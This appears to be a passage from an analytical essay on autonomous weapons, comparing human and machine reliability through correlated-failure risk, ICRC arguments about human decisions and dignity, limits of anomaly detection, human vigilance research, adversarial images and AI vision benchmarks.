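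However, the robot can wait because no person is in danger, and that is equally true of a remotely controlled robot. Arkin's argument therefore supports full autonomy only where remote control is impractical, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio link. Remote control does have limits, though. Cummings notes that drone crews still struggle to take in all the relevant information in a short time, even though they face no physical danger. Arkin's argument is also weaker for weapons that defend people. If a ship's gun waits too long, the crew may die, so D is large again. Finally, the robot's restraint depends on whoever sets the threshold, and an army that is short of robots may set it low.

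Arkin also says that robots could have sensors that see through walls, and that they need not feel anger or fall into scenario fulfilment. He doesn't expect them to be perfect. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes his main point to be that a weapon need only perform better than the average soldier. It traces his low opinion of that soldier mainly to a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq War.

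But a machine without human weaknesses can have others. In 1991 the software of an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia became less precise the longer it ran. *Machine Failing* recounts that the battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in their barracks. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so one mistake can recur throughout a fleet. Training can also give a system something like an expectation, so a recogniser trained at an army range may misidentify civilian lorries in a city.

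### Proof before use

Cummings agrees with Arkin that there would be a duty to use superior machines. She wrote in 2019 that armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon if it could be shown to outperform people at finding and identifying moving targets. She thought machines already outperformed people against legitimate targets that are fixed and well mapped, such as buildings. A Tomahawk cruise missile can strike within metres of such a target from more than 1,000 miles away. It uses stored images of the terrain and no machine learning, and she considered it much more accurate than a pilot.

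For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings wants rigorous tests showing that the weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to new events and respecting the rules of engagement. The weapon would also need strong protection against hacking. She thinks manufacturers and the military services that buy from them should have to supply the proof, to international standards that did not yet exist. She would also end the American practice of shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

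What she calls "meaningful human certification" requires that the weapon be tested and that senior people decide, before the attack, that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. The disputed standard of meaningful human control instead requires that people understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. She prefers certification because the person in control may have only seconds to decide. Heller takes up her proposal and adds that supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

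Cummings's own example from 1999 shows the limits of deciding in advance. American planners meant to bomb a warehouse in Belgrade, but faulty maps led them to the coordinates of the Chinese embassy, and their review process missed the mistake. A satellite-guided bomb killed three journalists there. Such missions usually take days or weeks to plan, so haste was not the problem, and a more precise weapon would still have hit the embassy.

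It is also hard to prove that machines will do better. Cummings wrote that engineers could not predict when a vision program would misidentify something, and even a much better one would still be exposed to events that no tester had foreseen.

### How firm the forecast is

Heller writes in his abstract that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers. He is more cautious in his conclusion, where he says that the advantages he lists do not guarantee that this will ever happen. The cautious version fits his evidence better, because most of it concerns the failings of people. As evidence of what machines can do, he cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, but that result is a poor guide to how well a system would recognise a uniform through smoke.

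Machines have improved since then and soldiers' psychology has not, so the forecast is reasonable. To test it, Trabucco and Heller propose breaking each legal task into steps and measuring how well people and machines perform each one. To spare a civilian lorry full of building supplies, for instance, an attacker must recognise it as a vehicle, distinguish it from a tank, see that it is civilian, and work out that its cargo is not ammunition. A machine might well do better than a soldier on the early steps but worse on the last.

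Even supporters of autonomous weapons would, for now, exclude many uses. Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, would keep them out of counterinsurgency, where they are likely to meet civilians, and confine them to intense wars between states. There they would perform narrow missions, such as countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He wants the weapons to work alongside soldiers and people to be able to override them. Cummings (2019) excluded every target that moves or appears unexpectedly. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) expects the weapons to remain "extremely domain-specific" for the foreseeable future. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) accepts some weapons with a human on the loop but would prohibit those with the human out of the loop.

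Arkin also called for a moratorium on deployment until research showed whether the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. Governments never agreed to one, and by 2024 autonomous drones were killing soldiers in Ukraine.

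## The case that average performance does not settle the matter

Arkin and Cummings both judge an autonomous weapon by whether it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Two objections apply even to a weapon that passes this test. The first is that a thousand copies of a program can make the same mistake on the same day, while soldiers mostly make their mistakes separately. The second is that a person must make the decision to kill and be accountable for it, however well a machine would have chosen.

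### One fault in every copy

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon works well under most conditions, and asks how much harm it could do, once it starts to go wrong, before a person could stop it. The answer depends on the size of its warhead, the number of shots it carries, the area it can reach and the time people need to notice the problem and intervene.

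He compares several weapons that attack radars. A pilot fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives onto a radar it finds. A drone with several missiles could search for longer and attack repeatedly. If all three carried the same software and it began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM would be unlikely to have a friendly radar in view during its short flight. The Harpy would be more likely to find one, but it could attack only once. The drone could keep hitting friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

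The danger also grows with the size of the fleet, because systems that share software, data or sensors can all make the same error at once. Such a correlated failure occurred when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific. Their computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, a problem that testing had missed. Scharre argues that people differ too much for thousands of them to make exactly the same mistake. An enemy can also exploit the similarity of machines, since a trick that fools one drone will probably fool the rest.

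### Perrow's account of accidents

Better testing would remove some shared faults, but Scharre thinks it cannot remove them all. His reason comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents sooner or later, even with careful staff. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can act.

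His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

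An autonomous weapon's software can face more combinations of weather, terrain, radar signals and enemy tricks than anyone can test, and the weapon can fire without waiting for a person to think. Requiring a person to approve each attack restores some time to catch errors. Scharre compares this person to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. Regulators turned to circuit breakers after May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index within minutes.

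The comparison doesn't quite show that a person is necessary, because the exchanges' circuit breakers are automatic. A weapon could have one too, such as a limit on the number of shots it may fire before someone renews its permission. But a regulator can stop every trader at once, while an army can pause only its own weapons and not the enemy's.

Other researchers are more optimistic than Perrow. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes their theory that good management and constant training can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. The US Navy's submarine record supports this theory. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had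 lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that every army could copy this. UNIDIR adds that safety competes with other aims in war. A commander may choose radio silence to hide an attack from the enemy, even though a radio link would allow someone to stop the weapon.

Perrow's claim is also weaker than it sounds. Given enough time, anything with a risk above zero will go wrong, and that includes soldiers. To choose between people and machines, an army needs to know how often each will fail and how badly.

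### A thousand engagements

Suppose an army expects to make 1,000 attacks in a campaign and must decide whether people or machines will choose the targets. In this invented example, people choose the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, and each error is independent of the others. That gives about 20 wrong attacks on average, and the total will usually fall between 11 and 29.

Machines choose wrongly only 0.5 per cent of the time, which gives about 5 wrong attacks. But there is also a 1 per cent chance that the campaign brings some condition nobody foresaw, and that it makes every machine wrong every time. The average for machines is therefore

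(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 15

The machines make fewer mistakes than people on average. In 99 campaigns out of 100 they make about a quarter as many, but in the remaining campaign they make 1,000.

A commander who cares only about the total number of mistakes over a great many wars should choose the machines. However, 1,000 wrong attacks at once may be much more than fifty times as bad as 20 over several months. An army can investigate 20 mistakes, compensate the families and correct its methods. A thousand could destroy much of its own force or bring another country into the war. On these figures, people are the better choice if the mass failure does more harm than about 1,505 separate mistakes would, because

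(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 1,505) ≈ 20

So the mass failure needs to be only about half as bad again as the number of attacks suggests.

The machines' lower average also depends on the 1 per cent, which nobody could measure in advance. If the true figure were slightly above 1.5 per cent, people would have the lower average as well. Experience would be a poor guide to the true figure, because an army that fought fifty such campaigns would still have a 60 per cent chance of never meeting the shared fault. If it never did, its records would show machines to be four times as accurate as people.

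Expert opinion may not help much either. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among NASA's working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among its managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 flights later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

### People share faults too

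The example makes people look better than they are by assuming that they err independently. Soldiers share training, doctrine and reports, and aboard the *Vincennes* one sailor's mistaken announcement helped to mislead a whole team. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, convinced officers for a time that a Soviet attack had begun. The next year a faulty chip caused another false alarm, and the president's national security adviser was told that 2,200 missiles were approaching before NORAD realised the mistake. UNIDIR notes that unusually safe organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, deliberately reduce the variation between people. This could also make their members more likely to make the same mistake.

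If people in the example had even a 0.5 per cent chance of a shared error that spoiled every attack, their average would rise to about 25, and they would face some risk of disaster. But a false belief would be unlikely to last through 1,000 attacks, because reports of the first few would reach people who could question it. In the false alarm of 1979, early-warning radars showed people that there was no attack, whereas a drone that has hit the wrong vehicle may have no way to detect its mistake. Human diversity is therefore a weaker protection than Scharre suggests, but people's access to other information and their freedom to stop still provide some protection.

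Armies can also limit the damage from a shared fault while continuing to use machines. With the same invented figures, the options compare as follows:

| Who chooses the targets | Average wrong attacks | Wrong attacks if a shared fault occurs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 | None assumed |
| One type of machine | 15 | 1,000 |
| Two types of machine, 500 attacks each | 15 | About 500 |
| One type of machine, 50 attacks at a time | 5 to 6 | About 50 |
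| One type of machine, with a person also approving each attack | Under 1 | About 20 |

Mixing two types of machine does not lower the average. Half the fleet becomes about twice as likely to fail as the whole fleet was before, and the whole fleet becomes a hundred times less likely to fail. These figures assume that the two types fail independently, which they may not if their makers used the same sensors or training pictures. In 2011, one tsunami disabled twelve of the Fukushima nuclear plant's thirteen backup generators.

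Attacking in stages helps more, as long as someone can recognise a wrong attack before launching the next fifty weapons. It suits an army choosing when to strike, but is little use to a ship facing dozens of missiles at once.

The last row looks best because a wrong attack requires both the machine and the person to be wrong. This result assumes that the person judges independently of the machine, and people often don't. In 2003, an American crew accepted a Patriot battery's mistaken identification of a British aircraft and shot it down. Requiring both to approve an attack would also let more genuine targets escape.

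Scharre therefore makes a strong case against letting many identical weapons attack before anyone has checked the results, but a weaker one for having a person choose every target. His evidence is also indirect. He wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, and he drew mostly on power stations, aircraft, stock markets and air defences with human crews.

### A person who decides and answers

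An average also doesn't show who suffers from the mistakes. In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, Scharre imagines self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 per cent, but the people who still die are ones a human driver could easily have saved. Weapons raise the further question of what an army owes to the people it kills on purpose.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, thinks a military owes a human decision to the people it may kill. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) focuses on the link between what a person intends and what a weapon does. The operator of a remotely controlled weapon decides to hit a particular vehicle at a particular place and time. A person who launches an autonomous weapon decides only that it may hit vehicles matching a technical description, within a certain area,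 during the next few minutes or hours. The ICRC says that if the link becomes too loose, the machine has in practice taken over the decision to kill. The ICRC does not specify exactly at what point this happens.

A looser link also weakens responsibility. A court might still punish the commander who switched the weapon on, but the ICRC wants someone who can justify the particular attack. The weapon's records could show that a man matched the description of an enemy fighter, without showing that anyone had considered whether to kill him. A soldier with the same man in his sights might have chosen not to shoot, even though the law allowed it.

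The ICRC's third concern is the dignity of the person killed, which it says depends on how the decision to kill was made as well as on the result. One version of this idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should treat a human being as a mere thing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on its blog, quotes two writers who think that programming a robot to kill treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object".

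None of these concerns depends on the machine making mistakes. The ICRC says a weapon could be highly reliable at attacking combatants and still be unacceptable. For this reason, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners to emphasise the principle that people should make life-and-death decisions, rather than the danger to civilians, which better technology might reduce.

The argument also has a legal version. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that the duties to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions fall on the people who plan, order or carry out an attack. Buying a more accurate machine doesn't fulfil those duties. Because nobody needs to intervene after the weapon is activated, the user must judge when activating it whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period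 in which it operates. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on targets, place and time. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as a single "attack" and when one begins.

Many people seem to share the moral intuition. In a 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them, though some opponents may have doubted that the weapons would work. Another survey that year is more informative because it compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that caused the same harm. Concern about human dignity was one of the main objections among the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff. This shows that people object to more than the weapons' results, but it does not show that they are right.

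### Artillery, blame and the cost in lives

Critics of the responsibility argument deny that these weapons leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that a sufficiently autonomous robot would do so, since neither its programmer nor its commander could fairly be held responsible for its actions. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that societies already assign blame when engineered systems fail. They argue that a weapon's maker is at fault if the weapon falls short of its tolerance level, the standard of reliability it has to meet, and that a commander is at fault for using it in conditions for which it was never approved.

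This answers the worry that nobody could be punished. It is a weaker answer to the ICRC's demand for a reason, because a person killed by a failure within the permitted rate dies by accident, not by anyone's choice. Simpson and Müller think responsibility is the wrong question. *Robots, Bridges, and Responsibiliy*, a student thesis, describes their test as whether the technology redistributes risk fairly. A weapon that halved civilian deaths by exposing one village to much more danger could fail that test despite its better average.

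Older weapons pose a problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a wood may not know who is in it, and a writer in Lawfare asks whether dying under artillery or machine-gun fire is more dignified than being killed by a machine. Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, finds that some of the ethical arguments do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that autonomous weapons might be preferable on grounds of dignity if they killed more humanely.

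The ICRC can reply that the gunner at least chooses the place and the moment, but this is a difference of degree. A weapon that searches one field for ten minutes may be closer to its user's intention than a barrage that lasts all night. The comparison therefore supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search more than it supports a ban on all autonomy. The ICRC treats landmines as a simple case of delegating the decision to kill, since the person who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it. But it also says that earlier debates about weapons restrictions focused on the weapons' effects, so the ban on anti-personnel mines is only a partial precedent for an argument about dignity.

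The hardest objection to answer is that the principle could lead to more deaths. If engineers removed the shared fault from the earlier example, machines would make 5 wrong attacks in 1,000 and people 20, so requiring a human decision would mean 15 more. The victims' families might reasonably ask why how the decision was made mattered more than their relatives' survival. The ICRC replies that the promised reduction in harm lacks evidence and depends on the circumstances, while the loss of dignity is a concern everywhere. This reply is fair for existing weapons, but it doesn't answer the objection if machines really do make fewer wrong attacks.

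When there is time, an army can avoid most of this loss by requiring a person's approval and also letting the machine block an attack. Scharre describes an American system that works this way to protect bases from rockets and mortars. It automatically closes the sky around friendly aircraft to fire, and a person confirms each target before it shoots. The person still decides whether to attack, and the machine prevents some mistakes. When there is no time for approval, or jamming has cut the radio link, the army has to choose between the principle and the lives that the machine might save.

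### If machines became better in every respect

Machines that were better in every respect would be less prone to both shared and individual faults, so Scharre's argument would no longer favour people. An army would still need good reason to believe the machines had improved that much, and a long run without a disaster would not be enough.

The moral argument would remain. The ICRC accepts that some autonomy may be compatible with human control, and it does not insist that a person approve every shot. But it would still require someone to understand what the weapon will do, decide to use it in particular circumstances, and keep its task, targets, area and time narrow enough to justify the attacks that follow. It also favours supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. These would be useful even with a faultless machine, since a ceasefire can make an attack wrong after the weapon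 is launched. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea could meet these conditions fairly easily, but the ICRC's ethical concerns might rule out autonomy altogether for weapons that target people.

Some versions of the argument would apply however well the weapons performed. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, argues that critics should object to these weapons because they are not conscious, not because they cannot think. On this view, a weapon that recognised civilians better than any soldier would be just as objectionable. But anyone who holds this view must explain why the attacker's consciousness matters enough to justify additional deaths. *Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate* proposes that those who want to permit the weapons should prove that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and that those who want a ban should prove any other reason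 for it.

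## Who is better at noticing that something is wrong

Anyone proving that an autonomous weapon can comply with the laws of war must show, among other things, that it will detect situations its designers did not foresee. Engineers try to give it this ability by adding an anomaly detector to the recogniser. According to *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the detector is meant to pick out unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person or some other fallback. On a weapon, the fallback could be to hold fire.

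### Scores and thresholds

An anomaly detector scores how unlike the training data each input is, and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. One common score is one minus the recogniser's highest confidence. If a picture gets 0.70 for "tank", 0.20 for "lorry" and 0.10 for "bus", the score is 0.30. For another score, the recogniser turns each picture into a long list of numbers. The lists for tanks form one cluster and the lists for lorries form another, and the score is the distance from a new picture's list to the nearest cluster.

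Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures what engineers want to know. They trained a recogniser on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score rated a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The recogniser had not had to learn the difference between dogs and cats, so it grouped the dogs with the cats. Confidence is no more dependable. It may be low for a familiar tank in a blurred picture, while the carnival float that passes for a tank gets an anomaly score near zero. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

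The choice of threshold matters too. Suppose the scores of normal pictures are spread in a bell curve around 0 and those of anomalies around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| Threshold | Anomalies caught | Normal pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 98% | 16% |

A lower threshold catches more anomalies, but it also flags more normal pictures because the two curves overlap. Engineers can control the false alarm rate, the share of normal cases that the detector wrongly flags. They do this by ranking each new score against the scores of normal pictures held back from training, as *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains. If they flag only scores that rank in the top 1 per cent, about 1 per cent of normal cases will set off an alarm. This works only while normal conditions stay the same, and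 a distribution shift such as the first snow of winter could make every picture score high. The method also doesn't guarantee how many anomalies the detector will catch.

### What a detector cannot learn

To measure how many anomalies a detector catches, engineers need anomalies to test it on, and they cannot collect the ones nobody has foreseen. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a detector trained only on normal examples could nevertheless come with a guarantee. If a share α of the cases it meets are anomalies, its overall error is

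R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out

where R_in is its average error on normal cases and R_out its average error on anomalies. They call detection learnable if some training method gets as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible error, given enough normal examples, whatever the anomalies turn out to be.

They proved that no method can do this without some restriction on the anomalies. One obstacle is that a fighter dressed as a farmer may produce exactly the same picture as a farmer. The best way to treat such pictures depends on how many of these people are fighters, which can't be learned from pictures of farmers. Fang and colleagues also proved that many kinds of detector can fail even when no picture could be both normal and anomalous. They found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the anomalies differ clearly from the training pictures in both subject and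 style, but concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion using a second measure of performance in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

A later analysis is somewhat more hopeful. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that a suitable method will succeed if every anomaly lies at least some fixed distance from everything normal, although it may be impossible to know in advance how many examples the method will need. Without such a gap, or some other helpful regularity in the data, they found that no detector may be able to guarantee success, because a finite set of examples never shows exactly where normality ends.

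These theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch whatever an enemy invents. The guarantees that do exist don't cover cases close to normal, and an enemy has every reason to keep its surprises close to normal. But the theorems don't show that people are better. A person who had only the picture could not pick out the disguised fighter either. People have an advantage over a detector trained only on normal cases, because they have heard of disguises and ambushes, but a large AI model trained on much of the internet shares that advantage.

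### One case in 10,000

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a medical test, and his figures work equally well for lorries. Suppose one lorry in 10,000 hides a rocket launcher. A detector catches 99 per cent of these and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million lorries, 100 hide launchers, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary lorries. The chance that a flagged lorry hides a launcher is therefore

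99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 per cent

How much this matters depends on whether an alarm makes the weapon hold fire or attack. If it holds fire, it passes up only about one legitimate target in a hundred, but if it attacks, about 99 of every 100 lorries it destroys will not be legitimate targets.

A checkpoint soldier with the same error rates would also be wrong about 99 of every 100 drivers he suspected. A second check would improve his accuracy, but a machine could use a second sensor in the same way. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first, about half the lorries that fail both will hide launchers. Searching where anomalies are common also helps. On a road where one lorry in ten hides a launcher, about 92 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be right.

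Axelsson, writing about break-ins to computer networks, imagined a small network that recorded a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intruder would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that a security officer who kept finding no intruder would soon learn to ignore all the alarms.

### People on watch

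People's attention and caution change during a watch, while a detector's threshold stays where engineers set it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 Britain's air force, worried that its radar operators were missing German submarines, commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He asked people to watch for two hours as a pointer moved round a blank clock face in short, regular steps, and to respond whenever it made a double step. Their performance fell after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

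Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at seeing the signal, or they may see it just as well but want stronger evidence before they respond. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of this research, describes an early review that cited more than ten studies in which people's ability to see the signal had not declined, and several, using a clock test, in which it had.

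People also miss more targets when targets are rare. The American psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for airport baggage screeners.

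Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and adding a second searcher. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and it also raised the number of false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed missed rare targets mostly to mind wandering. Part of the effect may also be reasonable, since someone whose suspicions nearly always prove false saves effort by suspecting less. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that fewer than 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

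These people at least knew what they were looking for. In 2013 Wolfe and two colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for small growths, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. An unforeseen event is more like the gorilla than the growths, so the result casts doubt on the assumption that people will spot whatever is out of the ordinary. It applies most strongly to people absorbed in a narrow task, such as a gunner following one vehicle. The findings about long watches apply more to sentries and radar crews than to a patrol that expects an ambush at any moment.

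### Distorted pictures

In early comparisons of human and machine vision, people did much better. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and three leading image-recognition systems the same pictures, degraded in twelve ways that included noise and weak contrast. People coped better with nearly all of the distortions. When the researchers trained a system on one kind of distortion, it overtook people on that kind but still did very badly on others, even when both kinds were visual noise.

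Seven years later, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), including Geirhos, reported in *LAION-C* that this lead had largely gone. By then, the web pictures used to train recognisers included plenty of blur and noise, so the team invented six distortions that hardly ever occur, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in total, each time looking at a picture for up to two and a half seconds and then choosing one of 16 categories. The best model did far better than the best person on three of the distortions and about as well on the other three, though people did better at the highest intensity of one that broke the picture into vertical lines.

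This is good evidence that machines can cope with some conditions that were missing from their training. But the winning score for each distortion came from the best of 58 models, and a weapon has to rely on the one it carries. Some strong models did poorly. One recognised only 25 per cent of pictures covered with stickers. Its score rose to 67 per cent after the researchers trained it on these distortions, but an army could not do that for a distortion it had not foreseen.

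In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that heavy blur is still often harder for machines than for people. They also compared which pictures each person and model got wrong. People's mistakes resembled each other more than they resembled any model's. This weakens the argument that people fail independently, because two soldiers looking at the same blurred image will tend to be wrong together. A soldier and a machine are more likely than two soldiers to catch each other's mistakes.

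### Pictures made to deceive

An enemy can also design a distortion to fool a recogniser. Training adjusts the recogniser's numbers to reduce its error, whereas an attacker keeps those numbers fixed and changes the picture to increase the error. In the notation used earlier for training, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the picture x that makes L(f(x + δ; θ), y) as large as possible. The change can be too slight for a person to notice.

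*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes image-recognition systems that mistook altered school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light falling on a stop sign, and an AI system mistook it for a 30-mph speed limit sign. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a person would never mistake a bus for an ostrich, so people should stay involved as a "fail-safe".

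That is a strong argument against relying on a camera and a recogniser alone, but deceiving a weapon on the battlefield is harder than these examples suggest. The attacker may not have the weapon's software, and the trick must work from many angles and in changing light. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) adds that many deceptive patterns are conspicuous to people or need colours that dyes cannot easily reproduce. It proposes a pattern with a limited palette, closer to ordinary camouflage, and tests whether it can fool four versions of a widely used detector.

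A human check is most useful against patterns that fool software but look conspicuous to people, which researchers are trying to eliminate. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing meant to fool both people and the software on a moving drone. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) blends vehicles into their surroundings. These methods aim to hide a target, which might cause a weapon to miss an enemy but would not by itself lead it to kill a bystander. A pattern that makes software mistake a bus for a tank would be more dangerous, but a person looking at the same bus would probably recognise it.

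Decoys are an older form of deception and can be made without any knowledge of software. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks, and NATO pilots bombed some of them. A good decoy looks the way the observer expects, so it will not get a high anomaly score. Usually something missing gives it away, such as the heat of an engine or tracks in the mud. An infrared camera can show that the heat is missing, and either a soldier or a well-trained machine might look for tracks, so neither people nor machines are clearly better at spotting decoys.

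### Faint signals, strange objects and things out of place

Machines have the advantage when an anomaly is a faint statistical signal, such as a slow rise in an engine's temperature or a slight change in the timing of radar pulses. They can measure such things continuously, while people get bored and do badly at long watches for rare events. Purpose-built detectors have this advantage, but general-purpose AI models are less reliable. *MarrBench* (2026) gave several of them a picture of a circuit board with two defects. Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen3.8-Max found both, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed a thin trace. People also see some subtle flaws that such models overlook. In *DistortBench* (2026), three people recognised excessive smoothing in 83 per cent of cases, against an average of 26 per cent for the models. However, the people recognised exaggerated colours only 25 per cent of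 the time.

People have been better than models at noticing strange objects, at least until very recently. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about pictures that defy common sense, such as a hand with six fingers. On the questions about anomalies, people scored 87 per cent and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 44, while guessing would have scored 28. One version of GPT-5 scored under 3 per cent, probably because it kept giving the right answer for an ordinary picture. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a separate study published in October, found that expectations still interfered with what newer models saw.

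The closest test to a military search used older models. *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025) had AI models fly a simulated drone to look for objects. In a city, untrained people found 67 per cent of ordinary targets and the best model found 42 per cent. In a harder search that needed many more steps, people still found 61 per cent, but no model found more than 7 per cent. When the task was to find whatever seemed out of place, the best model succeeded 36 per cent of the time. The objects included a giraffe and a tank in a city. Most people would recognise these as out of place, but there was no human score for this task.

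Newer models generally see much better than older ones. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat specialised programs at finding objects in pictures and equalled people at reasoning about flat layouts. But progress is uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but no model scored above 50 per cent on visual reasoning. The largest recent gap between people and models is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has 85 problems that require looking actively around a picture. Three people averaged 96 per cent in July, while GPT-5.5 scored 11 per cent and Claude Fable 5 less than 4. Both models have since had successors. A small drone also cannot carry the computers needed to run models of this size, so if jamming cuts its radio link, it has to rely on a weaker model.

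People's clearest advantage is in noticing ordinary things in the wrong setting. The convoy driver's deserted market street contains no strange object, and a detector might find nothing unusual in an image of it. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that most detectors that are good at finding factory defects look for damage or an odd appearance. They don't check whether a normal-looking thing belongs where it is. The same kind of anomaly can appear in a warning system. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted that America would begin a nuclear war with only a few missiles.

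*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could find anomalies in everyday photographs without hints. Of the 361 photographs, 309 contained something wrong. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 57 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Models did better with surprising or dangerous anomalies than with misplaced objects and broken patterns. When told what the anomaly was, they correctly explained why it was odd 80 to 91 per cent of the time, so their difficulty was in noticing it unprompted rather than a lack of common sense.

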